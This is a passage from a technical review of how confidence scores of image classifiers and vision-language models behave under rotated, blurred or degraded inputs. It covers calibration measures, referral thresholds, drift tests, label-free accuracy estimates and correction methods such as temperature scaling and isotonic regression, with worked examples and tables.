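Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, argue that such scores can look well calibrated without reflecting the reasoning that precedes them. They replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer in responses from Qwen3-VL-4B and its VL-Calibration version, leaving the other parts and the image unchanged. They then measured how far the distribution of stated confidence moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of replacements that moved it by 0.1 or less,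 as a range over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Replaced part | Original model | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Calibration training therefore made confidence less sensitive to all three parts. Yang and colleagues next hid increasing shares of the model's own text from its attention layers. Confidence fell modestly until three quarters of the text was hidden, then rose when all of it was hidden. On average across ten sets of questions, the VL-Calibration model was 0.012 more confident without its reasoning than with it, while the original model was 0.043 less confident.

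Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 57% of the VL-Calibration model's answers, and confidence did not systematically fall after them. This is weaker evidence, because a recheck that confirms a step should not lower confidence.

In another test, they inserted a single error into a description, a line of reasoning or an answer. On average, this lowered confidence by 0.059 in the original 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.053 in the trained one. A user relying on either model's score to catch a reasoning error would get almost no warning.

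The calibrated scores are still informative despite this criticism, since their AUROC of about 0.76 means that right answers usually score higher than wrong ones. The model still receives the question and the image when its reasoning is hidden, and it may estimate from them how hard the problem is. A score based on difficulty would help a user sort easy questions from hard ones but would miss an unexpected mistake on a question that looks easy.

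The size of the improvement is also less certain than the table of gains suggests. Yang and colleagues list the same ECE and AUROC values as Xiao and colleagues for each set of questions, so their figures are not an independent replication. Their main table gives the original 8-billion-parameter model an average ECE of 0.402 and an AUROC of 0.561, but their separate comparison gives 0.275 and 0.664 for the same model and the same ten sets of questions.

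### The leading models of late 2026

The 2026 results above on degraded images, token confidence and calibration training come from open models, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. VL-Calibration also worked on a 30-billion-parameter model, with an ECE of 0.082. Increasing model size alone may not reduce overconfidence. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL models were all overconfident on questions about medical images, and that larger versions were no better.

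Measurements of how the leading models of late 2026 handle degraded or rotated images are hard to find. The nearest results concern slightly older models and other visual tasks. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether models could tell real photographs from synthetic ones offered as legal evidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it stated a confidence of 5, but only 29% when it stated 7. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 66% to 21%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 72% to 55%. All three models were less accurate at the higher confidence level, but the task is unusual and may lead them to mistake convincing fakes for real photographs.

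*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to four answer options, shown either as text or as video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was overconfident with both, and barely less certain with video. Qwen2.5-72B was less certain overall, and much less certain with video than with text. Both models had low accuracy, so Gemini's confidence was more misleading.

Newer models have been easier to compare on text. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on questions it had to research and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident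 when it was buried among other material. Because these two models differ, it is risky to assume that all leading models share the near-constant confidence of small open ones. However, text results cannot show how either model would respond to a blurred or rotated picture.

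## What a confidence score says about reliability

A high confidence score is evidence that an answer is right if right answers get high scores more often than wrong ones do. How much a user should trust a confident answer also depends on how often the model is right on that kind of picture. A transformation can change both, so a score of 0.95 may be trustworthy on an upright picture but not on a rotated one.

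### Confidence as evidence

Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A model that is 95% accurate has odds of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If we call a prediction confident when its score is above some fixed level, such as 0.9, the rule is

odds that a confident prediction is right = odds that any prediction is right × likelihood ratio

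The likelihood ratio is the share of right predictions that are confident, divided by the share of wrong predictions that are confident.

Suppose a model is confident in 80% of its right predictions and 20% of its wrong ones. Confidence then multiplies the odds that a prediction is right by 4. On upright pictures the model is 95% accurate, so the odds rise from 19 to 76, and a confident prediction is right 98.7% of the time. On rotated pictures the model is 60% accurate, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 6, and a confident prediction is right only 85.7% of the time because errors are more common. If rotation also makes the model confident in half of its wrong predictions, confidence multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and a confident prediction is right 70.6% of the time.

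| Pictures | Accuracy | Errors that are confident | Confident predictions that are right | Other predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 95% | 20% | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| Rotated, same ratio | 60% | 20% | 85.7% | 27.3% |
| Rotated, more confident errors | 60% | 50% | 70.6% | 37.5% |

On upright pictures, even a prediction without high confidence is right more often than a confident one in the last row.

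Zhu and colleagues report figures that we can use to estimate real likelihood ratios. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a confidence threshold that passed 95% of the right answers also passed 45% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.1. On degraded versions of the images, a threshold that still passed 95% of the right answers passed 71% of the wrong ones on average. The ratio fell to 1.3, so a score above the threshold was weaker evidence that an answer was right.

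If a transformation lowers accuracy but doesn't change how scores are distributed among right predictions or among wrong ones, Bayes' rule also gives a correction. A score calibrated on upright pictures reflects the odds of 19 to 1 that a prediction on them is right. For rotated pictures, those odds are 1.5 to 1, so we multiply the score's odds by 1.5 / 19. A score of 0.99 then becomes 0.89, 0.95 becomes 0.60, and 0.80 becomes 0.24. This requires an estimate of the accuracy on rotated pictures, and the result is still too high if rotation has made the network more confident in its errors.

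### When a high score means nothing, or the opposite

A high score doesn't change the odds that an answer is correct if the likelihood ratio is 1. This happens when a model is equally confident in right and wrong answers, as one of the small vision-language models nearly was in very low light.

When the ratio is below 1, high-confidence predictions are less likely to be right than the others. For example, suppose a network is right 60% of the time, and 40% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones have high confidence. Its high-confidence predictions are then right 50% of the time, and the others 69% of the time. A user who can check only some predictions should start with the high-confidence ones.

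*HB-PVI* (2026) reports results from a system that recognizes human activities and predicts whether adapting its model will do harm. For one kind of adaptation, the cases with the highest predicted probability of harm, about 0.88, had the lowest observed frequency of harm, about 0.13. This shows that a score can be wrong in its direction as well as its size, although these are not class scores for images.

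An image network can also be most confident when there is nothing to recognize. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) replaced a growing share of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with random black or white ones. The confidence of NASNet, one of the most accurate networks of the time, fell until 60% of the pixels had been replaced, then rose. On pure noise, NASNet always predicted "window screen" and was more confident overall than on intact photographs. If a camera sometimes fails by producing such noise, a very high score for "window screen" may be a sign that it has failed.

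### Thresholds set on clean pictures

A common way to use confidence is to accept answers above a threshold and refer the rest to a person. *ShiftGuard* shows how to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Gogulapati (2026) trained a network that was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 and set aside 1,000 labelled images. For each candidate threshold, Gogulapati counted the accepted images and the errors among them, then calculated a cautious upper limit for the true error rate. Gogulapati then chose the threshold that accepted the most images while keeping this limit at or below 5%.

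The experiment compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration-set size, so the upper limits on their error rates were set to hold for all 315 together with 95% probability. Even a rule that makes no errors must therefore accept at least 171 calibration images before its limit falls below 5%. With 1,000 calibration images and the entropy of the class scores as the measure of uncertainty, the chosen rule accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the error rate among those was 2.05%.

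The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) note in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that most earlier methods for rejecting doubtful predictions make the same assumption. In the example above, a rule that accepts every confident prediction has an error rate of 1.3% on upright pictures and 14.3% on rotated ones, or 29.4% on rotated ones if half the errors are confident.

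The same arithmetic applies to alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets alarm thresholds for robots with guarantees on both the share of failures detected and the share of false alarms. Both guarantees are needed to set a lower limit on the probability that an alarm is a true failure. The theory does not support these guarantees on tasks outside the calibration data, where only measurements can show whether they hold.

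Some methods return a set of labels instead of a single answer, calibrated so that the set contains the right label with a chosen frequency. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) calibrated such sets on clean ImageNet pictures and tested them on degraded ones. The table shows the results at the strongest level of degradation. Its last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Degradation | Right label in the set | Empty set | Only wrong labels |
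|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Fog | 36% | 26% | 38% |
| Defocus blur | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Low contrast | 5% | 76% | 19% |
| Elastic distortion | 26% | 16% | 57% |

Low contrast caused the lowest coverage, but a user would notice the problem because three quarters of the pictures got no label. Elastic distortion, which warps the picture locally, is more dangerous because it left most pictures with a set of labels that looked normal but did not contain the right answer.

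### Ranking for referral, calibration for costs

If a doctor has time to check 100 of 1,000 scans, the hospital should send the 100 with the lowest confidence scores. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a badly overconfident model can still select scans well.

The size of the score matters when a user weighs the cost of checking a prediction against the cost of an error. Suppose a check costs 1 unit and an undetected error costs 20. If a prediction is right with probability p, accepting it costs 20 × (1 − p) on average, so a check is worthwhile when p is below 0.95. In the example, accepting a confident prediction costs 0.26 units on upright pictures, less than a check. On rotated pictures it costs 2.9, or 5.9 if half the errors are confident, so the user should check each one, but a score that stays at 0.99 would lead the user to accept them unchecked.

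*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compares real rankings with a perfect one, which places every right answer above every wrong one. If a model has accuracy a and the user accepts a share c of its answers, then under a perfect ranking the accepted answers have an accuracy of 1 when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. In the last row of the first table, the user accepts 68% of the answers. With a perfect ranking, 0.60 / 0.68 = 88% of them would be right, compared with the actual 71%.

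Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that this gap widened when they sheared, rotated or shifted a simple set of points arranged in two crescents. It also grew on degraded CIFAR-10 pictures and on tissue images from a different hospital. Therefore, when errors became more common, rejecting the least confident answers removed fewer of them.

### Calibration methods that make errors harder to find

On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. Any correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot change the gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks changes the order, and it reduced the gap most.

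Zhu and colleagues had reported in 2022 that popular calibration methods could make errors harder to detect. Mixup and label smoothing clearly did so on CIFAR-10, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Focal loss, which gives less weight to training pictures the network already classifies confidently, cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 4.14% to 1.60%, while the error-detection AUROC barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.7%. On ImageNet, the AUROC fell from 85.9% to 85.7% with mixup, 85.1% with label smoothing and 84.8% with focal loss.

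The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it may not reflect performance at the threshold a user chooses. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of right answers also accepted 41% of wrong ones with mixup and 45% without it, even though the AUROC was almost four points lower with mixup. The difference at this threshold could be chance, because each method had only three training runs and the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points. Zhu and colleagues also saw the AUROC fall late in training while accuracy was still rising, so a developer who keeps the most accurate version of a network may not keep the one whose scores best separate right answers from wrong ones.

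Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, confirmed the effect of label smoothing in larger networks, including a vision transformer. When at most 1% of accepted answers could be wrong, their networks trained with label smoothing had to reject almost every ImageNet picture. In one street scene, a network trained with label smoothing and one trained without it both misclassified part of a pavement as road, but only the one trained with label smoothing was very confident in the error.

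Their explanation starts from the training targets. Label smoothing with strength α lowers the average target for the predicted class by α × (q − 1/K), where q is the probability that the prediction is right and K is the number of classes. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the target drops by 0.089 if q is 0.99 but by only 0.02 if q is 0.3. Training therefore lowers the largest logit more on pictures the network is likely to get right. A network that fitted these targets perfectly would still rank its predictions correctly, but real networks fit some kinds of pictures much better than others. Rescaling each picture's logits by their overall size after training largely repaired the ranking.

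In language models, too, the method that does best on one of the two properties may not do best on the other. *HalluScan* (2026) compared six methods for detecting made-up statements. The method with the lowest ECE ranked fourth on AUROC, and the method with the highest AUROC ranked fourth on ECE.

### Adding a second source of evidence

A second signal can raise or lower the odds that an answer is right. Its likelihood ratio multiplies the odds if the two signals are independent among right answers and also among wrong ones. With odds of 2.4 from a confident score, a second signal with a ratio of 3 would raise the odds to 7.2, or 88%. The second signal could be agreement between transformed copies of a picture, or how clearly the network's features show that the picture has not been rotated or shifted. In *Trust, but Verify*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy was higher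 where the features showed this clearly.

Combining more signals doesn't always help. Gogulapati combined confidence and entropy with the distance between a picture's features and those typical of the predicted class. Including the distance lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. The test used only one network and clean pictures, and a more refined distance might do better.

### What a batch of scores can reveal

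A single score of 0.6 may come from an ordinary difficult picture. If hundreds of pictures in a row score lower than usual, something has probably changed. Sun and Lampert turned this into a test that needs no labels:

1. Under normal conditions, record the confidence scores of many pictures.
2. In use, collect a batch of m pictures. For every score level, compare the share of the batch below it with the share of the recorded scores below it.
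3. Raise an alarm if the largest difference exceeds √(−0.5 × log(α/2) / m), where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms.

This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.16 for 100 pictures and 0.05 for 1,000. In the example, 77% of predictions on upright pictures are confident, compared with 56% on rotated ones. A batch of 100 would usually be enough to detect that difference of 0.21. If half the errors are confident, the share on rotated pictures rises to 68% and the difference falls to 0.09, which is too small to detect with 100 pictures but large enough with 1,000. Confident errors therefore make the change harder to detect as well as more harmful.

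Sun and Lampert ran their test on five convolutional networks on ImageNet. It easily detected pictures flipped upside down or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. It did not detect mirror images, because the networks responded to them almost as they did to the originals, probably because their training included mirrored pictures. Missing a mirror image is harmless when recognizing most objects, but not in a task such as telling left-handed from right-handed people.

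A test that only checks for a lower average score can miss a change. The networks were more confident than usual on photographs of bobcats, which were not among the training classes. One-sided tests of the average never detected this change, while the full comparison always did with batches of 1,000. The high scores may have been reasonable, though, since ImageNet has a class for lynxes and a bobcat is a kind of lynx.

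An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but accuracy may not have fallen. A new mix of easy and difficult objects can also trigger an alarm. The test will miss a transformation that turns right answers into equally confident wrong ones, so it is least useful for networks whose confidence hardly changes.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The same scores can be used to estimate accuracy on unlabelled pictures. If 80% of right predictions and 20% of wrong ones are confident, and 56% of all predictions on rotated pictures are confident, the estimated accuracy is 60%. But this assumes that rotation has not changed how often right and wrong predictions are confident. If half of wrong predictions are now confident, the user sees 68% confident predictions and calculates an accuracy of 80% instead of the true 60%.

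In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compared several methods that depend on such assumptions:

- Average confidence takes the mean score as the accuracy. It is right if the model is still calibrated on average.
- Difference of confidences subtracts the drop in mean confidence from the known accuracy on clean pictures. It is right if accuracy falls by as much as confidence.
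- Average thresholded confidence, their own method, picks a threshold so that the share of clean pictures scoring above it equals the accuracy. The share of new pictures above the same threshold is the estimate. It is right if there are as many errors above the threshold as right answers below it.

The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on familiar data. Living-17 groups ImageNet animals into 17 classes, and its harder version uses kinds of animal that were not in the training data.

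| Test pictures | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded CIFAR-10 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Degraded ImageNet | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

The first two methods do badly because confidence usually falls less than accuracy. The threshold method is much better on degraded pictures but is still off by 14.5 points on new kinds of animal.

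Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a network labels a batch of pictures "9" with a score of 0.99. The labels are all correct if people wrote nines, but all wrong if they wrote sixes and the camera was upside down. The pictures and scores could be identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can reveal the accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, an assumption the upside-down camera breaks.

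*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) considers not only confidence but also how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. This would help with NASNet on noise, where the confidence scores were high but every prediction was "window screen".

The latest improvements adjust the scores separately for each class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, combined several such estimates. Across three classification tasks, including skin lesions photographed at other institutions, their average error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. They expect the method to work when a scanner or site changes, as long as confidence stays related to correctness in much the same way. For more severe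 changes, they recommend labelling a small sample.

Labelling a small random sample is a surprisingly competitive way to estimate accuracy. If the network's accuracy is 60%, an estimate from 200 labelled pictures is off by 2.8 percentage points on average, whatever the transformation. The sample also contains about 80 errors, enough for a rough check of how many errors the network makes with high confidence.

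### What a developer should report

A user could judge the scores from accuracy, ECE, confidence on errors and error-detection AUROC, measured at each strength of a transformation. The running example shows why one or two of these measures are not enough. Suppose confident predictions score 0.99 and all others 0.83. The model is then almost perfectly calibrated on upright pictures.

| Pictures | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence on errors | Error-detection AUROC |
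|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Rotated, same ratio | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Rotated, more confident errors | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The two rotated cases have nearly the same accuracy and ECE, but they need different remedies. In the second row, the scores rank answers as well as before, so correcting their scale would make them match accuracy again. In the third row, the ranking is worse, and no correction that preserves the order of the scores can fix it.

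A developer who recommends a threshold should also report what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers score above it at each strength. Users can then apply Bayes' rule themselves, using these two shares and an estimate of accuracy on their own pictures. The developer should also report the number of errors, since an AUROC or a confidence on errors based on three mistakes is very weak evidence.

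## Checks and corrections for transformed inputs

A user can test a doubtful answer by giving the network slightly altered copies of the picture and checking whether the answer changes. This finds some errors, but not those the network repeats on every copy. Correcting the confidence scores is harder, because the network's error rate on ordinary pictures doesn't show how often it will be wrong on transformed ones.

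### Comparing a picture with its copies

Bahat and Shakhnarovich, who saw a misclassified photograph's scores fluctuate across transformed copies, built an error check on this observation. The network classifies the original picture and, for example, its mirror image. The check then measures how far the two sets of scores diverge:

divergence = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the score of class k for the original and qₖ is its score for the copy. The divergence is zero if the two sets of scores are identical. For example, two pictures might both have scores of 0.90 and 0.10 in a two-class task. If the mirror image of the first picture gets 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.01. If the mirror image of the second gets 0.40 and 0.60, the divergence is 0.55. A user who flags every divergence above 0.1 would double-check only the second picture.

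Bahat and Shakhnarovich also trained a detector, a small network that receives the highest logits for the original and five copies and predicts whether the classifier is wrong. The copies are mirrored, slightly blurred, grey, or altered in contrast or brightness. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) added ImageNet results for the divergence. The table gives the error-detection AUROC for two classifiers. One was 72% accurate on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and the other was 81% accurate on ImageNet.

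| Signal used to find errors | STL-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.807 | 0.842 |
| Divergence from the mirror image | 0.809 | 0.852 |
| Detector, original picture only | 0.813 | 0.866 |
| Detector, original and five copies | 0.846 | 0.875 |

The divergence alone was barely better than confidence. On STL-10, most of the detector's advantage came from the copies. On ImageNet, the copies added only 0.009, and most of the improvement came from using several logits instead of just the top score.

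The detector needs labelled pictures from outside the classifier's training set, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on pictures it was trained on. It also takes six passes through the classifier instead of one. It improves the ranking of answers without changing any labels, but its output is not a calibrated probability, because its training gives errors extra weight to make up for their rarity. If 19% of answers are wrong but errors carry half the total weight, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a 19% chance of error.

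Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with mirrored pictures and one without, and found no meaningful difference in how well the check worked. Training with mirrored pictures only teaches a network to label a picture and its mirror image correctly, not to give both the same scores.

These figures are for ordinary test pictures, so they don't show how well the check works when the input is already rotated or blurred. The nearest test mixed STL-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers, and the detector had to flag both the house numbers and the misclassified photographs. Confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.818, and a detector trained only on familiar photographs gave 0.825. The AUROC rose to 0.898 when Bahat and Shakhnarovich also trained the detector on unfamiliar pictures from a third collection, which were not house numbers.

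### Grouping pictures by how their scores change

Transformed copies can also help correct confidence scores. *Improving Classifier Confidence using Lossy Label-Invariant Transformations* (Jang, Lee and Weimer, 2020) introduced ReCal, a method that makes a picture smaller or darker. This removes information but keeps the true label, so a well-calibrated network should give the same answer with less confidence. ReCal sorts labelled pictures into four groups, according to whether the predicted label changed and whether confidence rose, and fits a separate temperature for each group.

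The groups did differ in calibration. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, pictures whose label stayed the same and whose confidence did not rise were the best-calibrated group at about 80% of the zoom levels tested. Pictures whose label changed while confidence rose were usually the worst calibrated.

A small group can produce an unreliable temperature, so ReCal moves each temperature towards 1, the value that applies no correction. If a group holds 10% of the pictures and its best temperature is 3, ReCal uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. It then picks another zoom or brightness level, regroups the pictures and corrects again, until the ECE stops changing.

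On two ImageNet networks, zooming out in this way lowered the ECE to between 0.013 and 0.014 without changing the predicted labels, compared with 0.020 for a single temperature and about 0.05 for no correction. But the Brier score was almost the same as with a single temperature. This score is the mean squared difference between the class scores and the right answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). Fitting took 14 to 20 hours, and each new picture needs up to 20 extra passes through the network.

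ReCal could also change how answers rank by confidence, since two pictures with the same logits can fall into different groups. The team measured calibration but not the AUROC, and only on ordinary pictures. Under a shift, the four temperatures would be wrong if, for example, the network were right less often on pictures that keep their label than it was in the calibration set.

### Models that return only a label

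Some commercial services return a label without a score. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, estimated confidence for such models by submitting several randomly rotated copies and counting how often the original label came back. If that share is s, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × Φ⁻¹(s)))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and a is a constant fitted on labelled pictures. With a = 1, a share of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.50, and a share of 0.9 gives 0.78. The formula uses the share as a measure of distance from the decision boundary. If small random changes rarely push a picture across the boundary, the gap between its logits is probably large.

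| | CIFAR-100, MobileNet, no copies | Ten rotated copies | ImageNet, ViT, no copies | Two rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.759 | 0.731 | 0.853 | 0.843 |
| ECE | 0.241 | 0.047 | 0.147 | 0.128 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.500 | 0.811 | 0.500 | 0.608 |

Both calibration and ranking improved, but the comparison overstates the gains because Pitas and Arbel assume 100% confidence in every answer when no copies are used. This makes the baseline ECE equal to the error rate and the baseline AUROC 0.5. The method also loses some accuracy. For a MobileNet on ImageNet, using rotated, shifted and rescaled copies lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 66.9% and worsened the Brier score.

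Rotated copies generally worked better than copies with added noise. Pitas and Arbel tried to improve the results for noisy copies by replacing the normal distribution in the formula with one measured on CIFAR-10. For the MobileNet on CIFAR-100, this cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.010, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.538, so the scores were little better than chance at identifying errors.

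### Errors that survive the copies

A transformed copy can reveal an error only if the network responds differently to it. In the earlier cosine example, the logit gap in favour of the right class is 4 cos θ for a picture rotated by θ. Suppose a user receives such a picture and makes two copies, one turned back by 20 degrees and the other turned 20 degrees further:

| Rotation of the picture | Answer and confidence | Copy turned back | Copy turned further |
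|---|---|---|---|
| 95° | wrong, 0.59 | right, 0.74 | wrong, 0.84 |
| 120° | wrong, 0.88 | wrong, 0.67 | wrong, 0.96 |
| 180° | wrong, 0.98 | wrong, 0.98 | wrong, 0.98 |

The network gives a different answer for a copy only at 95°, where its low confidence of 0.59 was already a warning. At 180°, it makes the same confident mistake on all three versions. The formula of Pitas and Arbel would give this answer a confidence of 1, because Φ⁻¹(s) grows without limit as the share s approaches 1.

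In *Confidence Calibration Using Logits Transformations*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2021) give some evidence of how common stable errors are. They added random noise to the logits of four ImageNet networks instead of altering the pictures. When the noise left the label unchanged, the label was right 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% to 53% when the noise changed it. So 14% to 18% of the stable labels were still wrong. This share may be different for altered pictures, or for pictures that are already rotated.

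With a rotation-invariant network, comparing rotated copies reveals nothing, because the scores never differ.

Larger rotations would catch more errors in other networks. If the user turns the upside-down picture by 180 degrees, it is upright again, and the network labels it correctly with a confidence of 0.98. But if the user does the same to an upright picture, the network mislabels the rotated copy. A disagreement between the two answers therefore doesn't show which one is wrong.

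If a network correctly reads a 6 and its upside-down copy as a 9, the check flags a right answer because the true label has changed, whereas a network that answers "6" both times passes. Bahat and colleagues acknowledge that they choose transformations by intuition, without a principled definition of which ones are suitable. Anyone who uses the check should therefore measure how many right answers it flags on labelled pictures from the task.

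### Why a temperature fitted on clean pictures is not enough

Temperature scaling usually relies on labelled pictures from before the shift, which carry no information about accuracy after it. Two networks with the same logits on the same clean pictures get the same temperature, even if one is much less accurate on rotated pictures.

Labelled rotated pictures would supply the missing information, but one temperature may still not suit both clean and rotated pictures. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 3 on every clean picture and 2.5 on every rotated one, and is right on 90% of the clean pictures and 60% of the rotated ones.

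| Temperature | Confidence on clean pictures (90% right) | Confidence on rotated pictures (60% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 1.37 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 2.5 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 6.2 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

At a temperature of 1.37, the network's confidence is right for the clean pictures but 26 points too high for the rotated ones. At 6.2, it is right for the rotated pictures but 28 points too low for the clean ones. At 2.5, it is 13 points too low for the clean pictures and 13 points too high for the rotated ones.

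Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures for their satellite-image classifiers on 400 clean labelled images per dataset. At cloud level 3, applying these temperatures raised the mean ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Both groups already had a mean ECE below 0.04 on clean images, so the temperatures had little to correct.

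They also tried averaging the scores of five separately trained final layers. This reduced the ECE somewhat at cloud level 3, but not always at higher levels. For one network, Prithvi, averaging lowered the ECE by 0.026 at level 3 and raised it by 0.027 at level 5. All five layers receive the same features, so if clouds barely change those features, averaging cannot supply the missing sign that the input is cloudy.

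Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which averages over many functions that fit the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. But it tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The ordinary confidence scores also became worse at ranking answers. Under strong degradation, rejecting the least confident 10% of answers hardly raised the accuracy of the rest.

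### Calibrating on deliberately degraded pictures

A developer without labelled pictures from the new conditions can degrade the ones at hand. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) added noise to labelled pictures at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in equal steps until it was no better than guessing. They then used these pictures to fit standard corrections, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to the observed share of right answers using a step function that never decreases.

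They tested the corrections on changes they had not used to fit them. These were rotations, shears, zooms and shifts for CIFAR-10, and 19 kinds of degradation, such as blur and fog, for ImageNet. The table gives the mean ECE over all kinds and strengths of change for four of the 11 networks.

| Network | No correction | Temperature, clean pictures | Temperature, noisy pictures | Isotonic, clean pictures | Isotonic, noisy pictures |
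|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the most direct evidence that a correction can work for rotated and shifted pictures even when the developer fits it on a different kind of change. Noisy pictures include many low-accuracy cases that a clean calibration set lacks, although they do not resemble rotated pictures. Fitting on noisy pictures improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks and temperature scaling for nine. The clearest exception was VGG19 on ImageNet, where the ECE with temperature scaling doubled.

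A temperature fitted on noisy pictures also left the network about as badly calibrated on clean ImageNet pictures as it was with no correction, while isotonic regression kept it well calibrated. Isotonic regression may occasionally change a predicted label, but this had little effect on ImageNet accuracy.

The example with logit gaps of 3 and 2.5 suggests why isotonic regression can do better. Its step function could map the clean pictures' raw score of 0.95 to 0.90 and the rotated pictures' 0.92 to 0.60, which no single temperature can do. But if both kinds of picture had a raw score of 0.95, it would have to give both the same corrected score. The method therefore works only if confidence falls at least slightly when accuracy does.

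Tomani and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an ImageNet network that correctly recognized a doormat with 99% confidence but, from another viewpoint, labeled it a "hanky" with 91% confidence. Calibrating on clean pictures lowered confidence in the wrong answer to 85%, and calibrating on noisy pictures lowered it to 45%, while confidence in the correct answer stayed at 99%. In this example, the correction widened the gap between the two confidence scores without changing their order, so it is mainly a method for calibration rather than ranking.

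A developer who expects rotated inputs could rotate the calibration pictures instead of adding noise to them. Roschewitz and colleagues caution that such corrections generalize only as far as the artificial changes resemble the real ones.

### Unrelated pictures, training losses and ensembles

Across their eight tasks with real-world shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues tested another addition to the calibration set, pictures of textures unrelated to the task. They added about a tenth as many of these as there were ordinary calibration pictures. This improved calibration on shifted images, both for models trained from scratch and for those that started from a foundation model, and it helped more than the choice of correction method. With the textures included, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a recent method designed for shifted data.

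This addition needs no images from the new conditions, and the same textures worked for photographs and medical scans. However, it sometimes made calibration substantially worse on familiar images. Varying the temperature with an image's distance from known images in feature space helped on mammograms but made little difference on several other tasks.

Roschewitz and colleagues also compared training methods and found that, without later correction, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization usually gave the best results on shifted images. Entropy regularization rewards the network for spreading its scores over several classes. For models trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks. On two collections of ImageNet animals and objects, its ECE was half that of standard training.

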